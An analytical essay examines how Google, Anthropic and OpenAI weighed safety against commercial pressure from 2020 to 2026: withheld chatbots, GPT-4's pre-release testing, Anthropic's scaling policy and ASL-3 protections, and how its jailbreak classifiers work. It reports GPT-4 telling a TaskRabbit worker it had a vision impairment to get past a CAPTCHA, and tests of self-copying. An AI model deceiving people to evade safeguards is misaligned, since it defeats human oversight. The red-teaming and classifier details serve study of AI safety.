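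Google's executives also had commercial reasons for caution. Current and former employees told Kruppa and Schechner that the executives feared for the company's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in revenue that Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned in 2022. A chatbot threatened that business because it could answer questions directly, giving users less reason to look at a page of links and advertisements. It could also give wrong answers, as when tools built on LaMDA recommended restaurants that did not exist. Such mistakes would embarrass Google far more than a start-up, because people rely on Google for facts.

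So false answers were both a safety problem and a business problem, and we can't tell from the refusal to release Meena which one motivated Google. Google's treatment of its own researchers offers some weak evidence. In late 2020 the company blocked Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its research on AI ethics, from publishing a paper on the harms of large language models, and both soon left. Gebru said Google had fired her. Google denied this and said her research was not rigorous enough. In January 2022 Google refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a paper arguing that the largest models were especially vulnerable to attack and to leaks of private data.

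A wish to protect Google's reputation would explain why executives both withheld the chatbot and stopped their ethics researchers from publishing criticism. If the executives had mainly been acting on those researchers' advice, they would have had little reason to block its publication. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Google may have had honest doubts about the papers, but it suggests that reputation counted for at least as much as safety.

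### Google changes its mind

The release of ChatGPT is a better test, because it reversed the commercial incentive without changing the safety staff's concerns. Pichai took nine days to change the company's plans and order a set of AI products, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to persuade the review council to abandon its usual caution. Gennai, who attended the meeting, told her staff in a recording that Walker had called AI "the company priority" and added, "Let's get in line."

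In a January article about pressure on staff at Google and Meta to move faster, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harm. Google's public message stayed much the same. A spokesperson said the company was still testing its technology internally to make sure it was "helpful and safe", Fortune (2023) reported, in the same week that Google asked one of its teams in an internal memo to prioritise a response to ChatGPT.

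Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023. In a promotional video Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply. The mistake showed that the executives' earlier fear of embarrassment had been reasonable, although it happened during a hurried launch.

In March two reviewers from Gennai's group recommended blocking Bard's release because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements despite its safeguards. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from their report and played down the risks. Gennai replied that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She also said she had added risks to the document. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

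The reviewers in 2023 raised much the same objections that Google's leaders had accepted as decisive in 2020. To explain the different treatment, Google said that LaMDA had become safer and more accurate over the years, that it often reassesses the conditions for a release, and that it had launched Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debate. ChatGPT had probably also made the public more tolerant of chatbots that make mistakes. But none of this explains why Pichai sent a lawyer to get the review council to comply. The most likely explanation is that Google's leaders followed the safety staff's advice only while it suited the search business.

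Ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in 2022 that a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft still launched it in the Bing search engine in February 2023, and in mid-March laid off what remained of one of its largest ethics teams. The company said hundreds of other employees were still working on ethics.

Google's three years of caution hurt it badly, but mostly in ways its executives seem not to have expected. It gave up no existing revenue because it had no chatbot on sale, and keeping LaMDA out of search may even have protected some. It largely deferred any advertising income a chatbot might have brought in, since it could still add the technology to search in 2023. But it permanently lost its lead. De Freitas and Shazeer had built a chatbot more powerful than any then available to the public, yet by April 2023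 an estimated 100 million people a month were using a competitor's product. Google also lost both engineers.

The engineers' departure was the only loss that Google's leaders clearly foresaw, because Pichai tried to keep them and still refused to promise a release. The leaders' willingness to accept that loss makes this case slightly stronger than GPT-2's. However, they had strong reasons of their own to accept it, so the case is weak evidence of the safety staff's power.

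### Anthropic keeps Claude for research

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). *Inside Anthropic* (2024), by TIME's Billy Perrigo, dates the end of training to that summer. Anthropic was then a little over a year old and had about 50 employees. It needed money and had no search business to protect. Its staff were in awe of the model, and Dario Amodei knew that releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune.

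Amodei waited mainly because he thought releasing Claude might start a race among developers to build larger and more dangerous systems. He repeated this on Nikhil Kamath's podcast in February 2026, saying he had feared an arms race that would leave Anthropic too little time to build such systems safely (reported by NDTV). A secondary reason was to do further safety testing inside Anthropic.

All of these accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, when a company could boast of having held back a similar product. Anthropic, then a research company of 50 people, might also have waited because it had nobody to build and run a consumer product. But it made its statement in March 2023, less than a year after the decision, and the statement fits Amodei's argument for withholding GPT-2 in 2019, when he worked at OpenAI.

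### What waiting cost Anthropic

On the podcast, Amodei called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that". Perrigo wrote that the decision had likely cost the company billions of dollars, but did not show how he reached that figure.

Perrigo's estimate of billions is plausible with hindsight. By early February 2023 OpenAI had agreed a $10 billion deal with Microsoft, while Anthropic was reportedly in talks to raise $300 million, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose that the blog post *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (2023) reprinted. Investment isn't profit, because investors receive part of the company in return, but it pays for chips and staff that a smaller competitor can't afford. Perrigo's estimate would hold if an earlier release had won Anthropic even a quarter of what OpenAI got,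 or $2.5 billion.

Executives' expectations at the time matter more than hindsight, however, and in the summer of 2022 few people expected a chatbot to succeed on this scale. Roose reported that some OpenAI employees had doubts about ChatGPT before the launch, and that some thought it might seem boring because the model behind it was two years old. A chatbot from Meta had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn another AI project, Galactica, after three days.

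Running a popular chatbot is also expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of an average ChatGPT conversation at "single-digit cents", which Roose took to mean millions of dollars a week. At an assumed $3 million a week, running an equally popular chatbot for a year would have cost Anthropic $156 million. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, then Anthropic's best-known investor, had invested $500 million in total.

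Even so, the expected cost was significant. If Anthropic's leaders thought a release had only a 5% chance of a success worth $5 billion to the company after running costs, they gave up an expected $250 million by waiting, or half of FTX's investment. These numbers are invented, but the sum would have to be many times smaller to be trivial for a start-up with 50 employees.

Holding Claude back probably only delayed most of Anthropic's sales to businesses. A firm that would have paid for Claude in 2022 could do so from March 2023, and Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion by mid-2024. But Anthropic also missed about three months in which it could have had the consumer market almost to itself, and the public's first experience of a capable chatbot was ChatGPT. Many of those users never had a reason to switch, so Anthropic lost the revenue it would have earned from them.

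The decision also earned Anthropic goodwill. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety above money, and CSET's *Decoding Intentions* treats it as a costly signal. Jack Clark, who left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". He was speaking two years later about the whole company's strategy, so the remark doesn't show that this safeguard was meant to pay for itself. It's also hard to believe that anyone in 2022 expected goodwill among safety researchers to be worth as much as the first successful chatbot.

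### Who decided, and whether it slowed the race

Perrigo presents the decision as Amodei's own, and neither Perrigo nor Anthropic mentions a safety team persuading him. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they did not trust its leaders, and they set up their company so that it could sacrifice profit for safety. The case is therefore good evidence that executives do not always put competition first, but it does little to show that employees can change the minds of those who do.

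Several of Anthropic's founders had been the cautious insiders at OpenAI in 2019. They gained the power to make an expensive decision by leaving and becoming executives, which may suggest that they could have achieved little by staying.

Critics also doubt that the restraint did any good. In online discussions of Anthropic's 2023 statement, one participant claimed that word of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. The participant saw about a 30% chance that OpenAI developed ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a Claude demo. If so, Anthropic helped start the race it was trying to avoid and let a competitor take the early lead.

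Roose's reporting is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it. In mid-November 2022 OpenAI's executives told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, and people who knew about the decision said some executives were worried that rivals would get there first. Those rivals could have included Anthropic, but they could equally have been Google, which had publicly demonstrated LaMDA, or Meta, which had already released a chatbot.

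Another participant in the discussion replied that OpenAI was responsible for releasing ChatGPT and that credit and blame should follow the action. The same person ranked the options from the one that speeds up AI development least to the one that speeds it up most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, publicising it, and selling it. On that ranking, Anthropic did better than it might have, but worse than if it had never trained Claude. A leak would greatly reduce the benefit to the world of holding Claude back, even though Anthropic would have given up just as much.

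Amodei estimated that "probably the world gained a few months". Based on the dates, the gain could have been three to six months, depending on when Anthropic could have launched. The world gained this time only if a Claude released in mid-2022 would have alarmed Google as much as ChatGPT did, and a chatbot from a small, little-known company might have attracted much less attention. Amodei told Perrigo that waiting was probably right but "not totally clear-cut", since a race began anyway.

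After OpenAI launched its chatbot, Amodei concluded that the arms race was under way and that Anthropic could now release its model. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. The release was consistent with Anthropic's reasons for waiting, since it had wanted to avoid starting a race, but it also meant that the restraint lasted only until a competitor launched.

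Money may also have influenced Claude's release. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and one reader of Anthropic's statement recalled that a limited release of Claude followed about two months later, shortly before Google invested. A year after Claude's launch, in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3, which was by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public.

### OpenAI tests GPT-4

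OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The *GPT-4 System Card* describes OpenAI's work between those dates and is an early example of the safety reports that developers now publish with their models.

In August the company began recruiting more than 50 outside experts to attack the model. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and medicine. They tested an early version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but given few safeguards, and later versions with some of the safeguards added. The early version would help users plan attacks and find websites selling illegal goods.

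One tester connected it to a search engine for scientific papers, a database of molecules and a tool for checking suppliers' stock. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the tester used this combination to find similar compounds for sale, though one supplier asked for a university or laboratory address when the tester tried to buy. OpenAI pointed out that the same method might find substitutes for dangerous chemicals.

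The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an independent non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money without human help, and found that it mostly could not. In one test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit for help getting past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment.

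OpenAI used what it learned to retrain GPT-4 to refuse more dangerous requests and state falsehoods less often. It also trained classifiers to help staff detect customers who broke the rules. OpenAI reported on its product page, *GPT-4* (2023), that the released model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers.

Those figures, however, compare GPT-4 with the previous model rather than with GPT-4 as it stood in August. Some of the improvement in accuracy must have come from GPT-4 being a better model, so the percentages overstate the effect of the months of testing.

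The testing also had gaps. OpenAI ran an internal attack exercise on the release version on 10 March, four days before the launch, although it had tested similar versions earlier. ARC never had access to the final model, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better than the versions ARC had tested. OpenAI acknowledged that no one could reliably judge the risk until ARC had tested that model and trained it further for the task, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for those experiments.

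### Who wanted the time

OpenAI said it spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch, partly because it feared that a faster release would make competitors lower their standards. It did not say who had asked for the time or whether anyone had objected.

The schedule suggests that nobody had to fight for it. Roose's sources said that OpenAI had been working towards GPT-4 all year, had the model nearly ready in November after months of testing and adjustment, and planned to release it in early 2023. It came out in mid-March, so any delay beyond the plan lasted only weeks. Safety staff may have helped set the original timetable, but there is no sign that they extended it against executives' wishes.

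A company that cared only about sales would also have had to do much of this work. A newly trained language model merely continues text, and OpenAI noted that even its expert testers found GPT-4 difficult to use in that state. Turning such a model into a helpful assistant takes months of further training, and reducing falsehoods makes the product both better and safer. Fortune (2023) called the period "six months of fine tuning for safety and ease-of-use", which seems fair. Perhaps only a few of the seven months were a delay for safety.

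The clearest evidence of the safety staff's influence comes from disputes, several of which the staff seem to have lost. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety committee to approve new features. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board that the committee had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts this from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey. Altman also didn't tell the board that Microsoft had released an early version of OpenAI's technology in India before completing a required safety review. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, later said that the requirement had been "completely ignored".

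A similar dispute concerns Bing. Microsoft launched its chatbot there in early February 2023 and later acknowledged that it had been running on GPT-4, so part of the public was using the model five weeks before its official release. Some users got disturbing replies, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, said in 2024 that some staff thought Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied it, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

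The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that the launch had frustrated OpenAI's alignment team. After the release, Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher, wrote to board members that the company was putting product and revenue first, model capabilities second, and alignment and safety third. He probably would not have written this if his team had just won a costly delay.

### What the wait cost OpenAI

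OpenAI could delay GPT-4 without losing much revenue because it already had ChatGPT. Anyone who wanted a chatbot in the winter of 2022 could use ChatGPT for free, and from February 2023 could pay $20 a month for a better service. No competitor had a model as good as GPT-4 on the market, so most customers who would have paid for GPT-4 in December paid for it in March instead.

If an earlier launch would have brought in a million subscribers three months sooner, OpenAI gave up $60 million in revenue, or 0.6% of its deal with Microsoft. The million is a guess, and the estimate leaves out business customers, who would raise it, and the cost of serving subscribers, which would lower it.

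Because chips were scarce, OpenAI gave up even less by delaying GPT-4. ChatGPT often broke down that winter because OpenAI had run out of processing power. When OpenAI released GPT-4 to subscribers, it limited them to 100 messages every four hours, and soon afterwards to 25 every three hours. An earlier launch would have diverted chips from ChatGPT while it was gaining millions of users, so OpenAI might have chosen to wait even without safety concerns.

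The launch of ChatGPT says more about the executives' priorities than the delay of GPT-4 does. Staff built ChatGPT in thirteen days around an older model, and the executives wanted it out partly so that competitors wouldn't upstage them. Toner said that the board was not told in advance and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune (2024)). OpenAI was holding GPT-4 back partly to avoid accelerating a race, but the launch of ChatGPT set Google and Microsoft racing anyway. Some OpenAI executives had hoped that users' feedback would improve GPT-4, and the company did use it to make the model safer, but that benefit looks small compared with the launch's effect on competitors.

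OpenAI deserves some credit for not rushing GPT-4 out in December 2022, when Google was hurrying to catch up, but a longer wait would have been a much harder test. The company asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect the pace of the race. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would slow it, but OpenAI launched the model in March 2023. If it had waited until September, Claude and Bard would already have been available, and many of the sales OpenAI missed would have gone to competitors for good.

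## 2023 to May 2025: Anthropic's safety policy and the activation of its stronger protections

OpenAI decided how long to test GPT-4 after training the model, while competitors were catching up. Later in 2023, Anthropic tried to settle such questions in advance. In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023, the company listed dangerous abilities that future models might have and promised to put particular protections in place before releasing any model that had them. Anthropic acted on this promise on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and applied its stronger set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for the first time.

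### How the policy worked

The policy dealt only with catastrophes, which Anthropic (2023) defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The company modelled its safety levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2 because it could give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be of much use. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

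For each danger, Anthropic needed a capability threshold, a test for it, and a set of protections. The threshold for weapons, as worded in 2025, was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Staff had to test whether a new model could do this. If it could, Anthropic had to secure the model's weights against theft and make the released version hard to misuse.

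To get early warning, Anthropic required staff to test a model during training every time its effective compute (a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method) grew fourfold. They aimed to set the tests so that the real danger would begin only at six times the effective compute at which a model first triggered them. A model that just missed triggering a test would therefore be tested again at four times the compute, before it reached the danger point. If a model triggered a test before the protections were ready, Anthropic had to pause training while staff worked out whether the test was too sensitive. If it wasn't, they could resume only once the security measures were in place.

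These figures look more precise than they were. Anthropic had not finished its biological tests when it published the policy, and it acknowledged that such tests were fundamentally difficult. Its staff still had to write the tests that would determine whether the expensive protections applied.

### Who wrote it and who had to approve it

The idea came from outside Anthropic, which credited Paul Christiano and ARC Evals. ARC Evals was the part of the Alignment Research Center that had tested GPT-4, and it later became the independent group METR. Holden Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he helped METR develop the idea and pitch it to companies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic.

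Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did much of the writing on the safety policy himself. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), he says he spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months, wrote several drafts from scratch, and devised the system of safety levels. Another co-founder spent half their time on it over the same three months.

The board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Christiano was one of its five initial trustees, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, an online discussion of the announcement. A Responsible Scaling Officer had to make sure the company kept its promises and report to the board and the trust every quarter. The first two known officers were both co-founders. Jared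 Kaplan, the chief scientist, took over from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, according to *Draft:Sam McCandlish*, a draft encyclopedia entry.

The safety team could therefore test a model and report its findings, but it could not veto what the founders and the board decided to do next.

### A promise becomes a deadline

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written around the time of the summit, described the company's commitment to pause or delay as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic had also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and had predicted that the ASL-3 requirements would become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. Nick Joseph, a co-founder who ran the first stage of model training, called the protections "very costly and difficult-to-implement" in a May 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours.

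These statements are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders expected the safeguard to be expensive. But they accepted the expense before they knew when it would come or how large it would be.

With the RSP, Anthropic settled in advance the usual argument over whether a new filter is worth the money and the delay. It could not release a sufficiently dangerous model until the filter worked, so anyone who wanted the revenue also needed the safety team to succeed. Joseph said this put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams. Every week, someone on a safety team asked him when the company would reach ASL-3, because their work had to be ready by the time a model reached a certain capability, and nobody knew when that would happen.

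Anthropic could still have gotten out of the commitment. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. Its board could also amend the policy without an emergency. No outsider judged whether Anthropic complied, and the only penalty for breaking the policy was possible damage to the company's reputation, as Perrigo noted in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, his TIME article on the activation.

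Karnofsky thinks the policy worked without being an unbreakable promise. In his view, it worked mostly because everyone at Anthropic knew that the leadership had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered that goal met resistance. This is plausible for a company whose leaders cared about the goal, but a similar policy would give much less protection at a company whose leaders had adopted it for show.

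### The tests on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under ASL-2. Staff judged it far enough below the weapons threshold, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, and they expected later models to approach the threshold. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to put stronger protections on its most advanced upcoming model even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready in time and to start finding their faults.

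One test measured how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). The control group had only basic internet resources, while another group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on the key steps. Kaplan told TIME that participants did significantly better with Opus 4 than with Google search or earlier models.

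Other results were mixed. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Red-teamers saw substantially more risk in parts of acquiring a weapon. But The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reported that they also saw critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. In groups this small, one or two unusually able participants could noticeably change the average. Someone who can write a good plan may also still fail in the laboratory. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked more broadly whether such tests measure the danger.

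Anthropic activated the protections without concluding that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Kaplan said the company couldn't rule out the risk and wanted to "bias towards caution". Anthropic called the protections provisional and said it might remove them if further tests showed the model didn't need them.

The decision was less voluntary than the word "precaution" suggests. As Anthropic explained in its announcement, the RSP by then required stronger protections for any model that staff had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Without that rule, a product manager could have correctly argued that nobody had proved Opus 4 dangerous. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that after nine more months of work, including a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If safety staff had needed to prove danger first, the protections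 might still not have been in place.

Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released on the same day, had improved less on the weapons tests and stayed under ASL-2. Customers who disliked the new ASL-3 restrictions could use it instead.

### How Anthropic guarded the weights

Under ASL-3, Anthropic protected the model's weights from theft and added classifiers to the released model, which blocked a narrow range of dangerous biological information. It described the extra computing the classifiers needed as moderate.

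Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Many were standard practice at other security-conscious companies. The most unusual was a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model weights. Weights are very large files, so the limit makes them slow to steal. If the weights took up 1,000 gigabytes, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second, but would need about six weeks at one gigabyte per hour, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary and expected to lower them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult.

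Employees who needed access to the weights now had to identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval. Their access expired automatically. A hacker who took over one employee's account could no longer reach the weights through that account alone.

The company also used an allowlist to restrict its computers to approved software. Programmers working on sensitive code had to sign their changes cryptographically and sometimes obtain extra reviews. To limit delays, Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, and the company said these code controls did not significantly slow its engineers.

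Anthropic made these measures company policy even though they inconvenienced the researchers and engineers who built the product. The careless developer Shlegeris describes would have rolled them back.

### What the protections cost

Anthropic's own staffing figures suggest that it only just met its security commitment. It had expected ASL-3 to require 5–10% of employees to work on security and related tasks, and it reported 5.2% in May 2025. Joseph had put the share at 8% a year earlier. The two figures may cover different jobs, and the number of security staff may have risen as the company grew, but the share of staff working on security did not rise as the deadline approached.

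Anthropic would have needed much of this security anyway to protect its trade secrets, so only the security it would otherwise have skipped or delayed counts as a cost of the RSP. Karnofsky thinks the policy led Anthropic to build its security capacity more aggressively and to work harder on limiting outgoing data. He also worries that it drew effort away from less glamorous security work that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

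The effect on revenue was probably small, and Anthropic intended it to be. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told Perrigo while the company was finishing the protections. He said Anthropic was trying to block only the most dangerous misuse, which did not include some lesser biological weapons. He also hoped that if Anthropic could constrain itself without hurting its business, other companies might improve their safety practices.

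There is no sign that the protections delayed Opus 4. A delay could have been expensive, because Anthropic was earning over $2 billion a year. If the new model was going to raise revenue by a quarter, which is a guess, holding it back for four weeks would have put about $38 million in sales at risk, though some customers would have waited. Anthropic avoided this possible loss by starting work on the protections after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which took several months of engineering.

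Kaplan's remarks therefore partly support the doubters. Anthropic's executives accepted a safeguard that they had worked hard to keep from burdening customers. The burden on the company itself was greater, because it had to redesign how its staff handled its most valuable files and keep classifiers running on a leading product. ASL-3 seems to have taken a lot of staff time and effort, but the evidence from its launch does not show that it reduced sales.

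### The charge of backpedalling

Critics said that Anthropic had met its commitments partly by changing them. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025) pointed to the company's 2023 promise to define ASL-4, the next safety level, before it first trained an ASL-3 model. That promise covered both the dangerous capabilities and the tests for their warning signs. By May 2025, Anthropic had outlined the capabilities but had not included detailed warning-sign tests in the policy.

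Critics also objected to a change in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect eight days before the launch. The company no longer promised that ASL-3 security would stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Critics thought the exemption might cover a large fraction of technical staff, and they suspected that Anthropic had changed the requirement because it could not meet the old one.

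The promise about foreign governments had weakened too, as a comparison with the 2023 text shows.

| Subject | Earlier promise | Promise in force at the launch of Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The next safety level | Define ASL-4 capabilities and warning-sign tests before training an ASL-3 model | Capabilities defined in outline, no detailed warning-sign tests |
| Theft by employees | Protect the weights even from staff with access to the systems that process them | No promise against staff with that access |
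| Theft by foreign governments | Make stealing the weights significantly expensive for a state | No promise against state programmes that specifically target Anthropic |

A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also said it had defined the ASL-4 thresholds and had determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4 protections. The spokesperson denied that the company could change the policy whenever it liked, saying that the board had to approve changes in consultation with the trust. Lovely replied that the trust appeared to be behind schedule. The trust was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

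Anthropic explained the change concerning employees by saying that stolen weights contribute little to the danger from amateurs. That is a reasonable argument about Opus 4, because a novice who needs help with basic biology is unlikely to be able to break into Anthropic. The argument is weaker if criminals steal the weights for profit and then spread them. Karnofsky later gave a less flattering explanation of the confusion, saying that some people at Anthropic had believed they were aiming to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access. He considered that aim unrealistic in the time they had, and thought the company probably met the lower standard even without the limits on outgoing data.

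The dispute continued after the launch. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* argued that the exemption for insiders could not reasonably cover employees of cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, who might also have access to systems holding the weights. Anthropic's side answered that the May revision had put this threat out of scope.

The critics are right that Anthropic retreated from what it had first promised. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it ever broke the rules in force, because it has not published when it decided that Opus 4 might need ASL-3 or what security it had on that date. Anthropic dropped its promises to stop a determined foreign government or a trusted engineer before those promises could delay a launch. Keeping them would have been far more disruptive than the measures it adopted. Those measures were still considerable,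 but they were closer to what the company could manage.

### What the staff added

Amodei and his co-founders wanted a policy of this kind and wrote it themselves, so the safety team did not have to persuade them. Karnofsky, who advised on carrying out the policy from about 2024 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, provides the best evidence on whether the founders' wishes would have been enough without the staff. He believes Anthropic made its models more resistant to jailbreaks than it would have without "something very much like the RSP".

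According to Karnofsky, researchers developed the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks. Engineers then had to build them into the production systems and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to handle complaints about false positives, decide which customers deserved exemptions, and get the cloud companies that sold Claude to apply the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. He thinks that without a shared commitment, only some of them would have made the effort, and the protection would have been weak.

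Karnofsky has reasons to favour the policy. He helped invent the general approach, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. But he also says that he is unsure whether resisting these jailbreaks was worth the effort, and that he had been pushing to replace the policy since February 2025, three months before the launch of Opus 4. These admissions suggest that he was not simply trying to praise the RSP. A critic who replied to him doubted that the work had achieved much, estimating that about ten hours' effort would still jailbreak any model, but admitted to having thought about the matter for only about five hours. Even if the estimate was right and the safeguard was weak, it could still have been costly for Anthropic.

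Staff also supplied the evidence that led Anthropic to activate the protections. If employees had run only a few easy tests, Kaplan could not have said that the company was unable to rule out the risk. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a human trial of this kind for Anthropic but for none of the other six developers it compared. Anthropic's testers had looked harder than theirs for a result that would create work for the rest of the company. The founders had asked for such tests, but the quality of the tests depended on the people who designed and ran them.

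After the launch, the staff's written justification made the protections harder to weaken. Karnofsky helped write a report for the board and the public explaining why Anthropic believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. When colleagues later proposed exemptions or changes to the classifiers, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain them in the next update. Anyone who wanted a looser safeguard therefore had to defend the change, though this didn't give the safety staff a veto.

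This kind of influence depended on the company being able to accept the consequences of a bad test result. As Anthropic began to prepare for ASL-4, Karnofsky saw "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities, because the policy would otherwise have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements, but he considered the incentive harmful. With Opus 4, staff could report an uncertain result and Anthropic could still launch on schedule. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause in February 2026, before any test result had forced it to choose between keeping that commitment and launching a model.

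## 2024 to January 2026: How the deployment classifiers work and what they cost

The classifiers that Anthropic switched on with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 grew out of a research project by its own safety staff. They are a good test of the claim that insiders win only inexpensive concessions, because Anthropic has published estimates of the extra computing they require. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated this at 23.7%. A year later the company described a successor that caught more attacks and added about 1%. A sceptic can reply that the researchers got their safeguard adopted by making it inexpensive to run.

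### From written rules to a working filter

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a universal jailbreak defeats that training across a whole subject. The project aimed to stop universal jailbreaks in particular because making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers needs nearly all of them to be good.

Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a 50-step process. They assumed that someone with an unguarded model gets each step right 95% of the time, which gives about an 8% chance of finishing. If the classifiers reduce 40% of the answers to half their usual detail, and those steps then succeed only half the time, the average chance per step falls to 77% and the chance of finishing falls to about two in a million. Real steps are not independent, and a novice can go back and fix a mistake, so the numbers only illustrate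 why a filter that lets some harmful answers through can still be worth having.

The researchers first wrote a list of rules, which they called a constitution. In the version for chemical weapons, the forbidden part covered acquiring, purifying and scaling up restricted chemicals. The allowed part covered school chemistry, household products and common medicines, as well as borderline material that a crude filter would block, such as very general remarks about chemical weapons. It also included harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, which were left to other safeguards. When the researchers left the allowed part out of the training data, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of false positives.

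Next, they had a version of Claude without refusal training write requests in every category and answers to them. They made more examples by translating, rewording and disguising these with known jailbreaking techniques, and added harmless conversations collected from contractors. Because the examples come from the list of rules, staff can respond to a new danger by editing the list and generating new data.

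The researchers then trained two language models on the examples to act as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the reply while Claude is writing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if that probability passes a set threshold.

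The output classifier was hard to train because each example had only one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole reply. The researchers penalised the classifier at every token for the gap between its estimated probability of harm and that label. As training went on, they gradually replaced each probability with the highest one so far in the reply. This matches real use, where the system doesn't resume a reply after stopping it. In about 1.2% of 10,000 test attacks, the system stopped the reply only after harmful information had appeared.

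### Monitoring, bounties and exemptions

Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to be sufficient on their own. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the other safeguards the company had in place for Opus 4.

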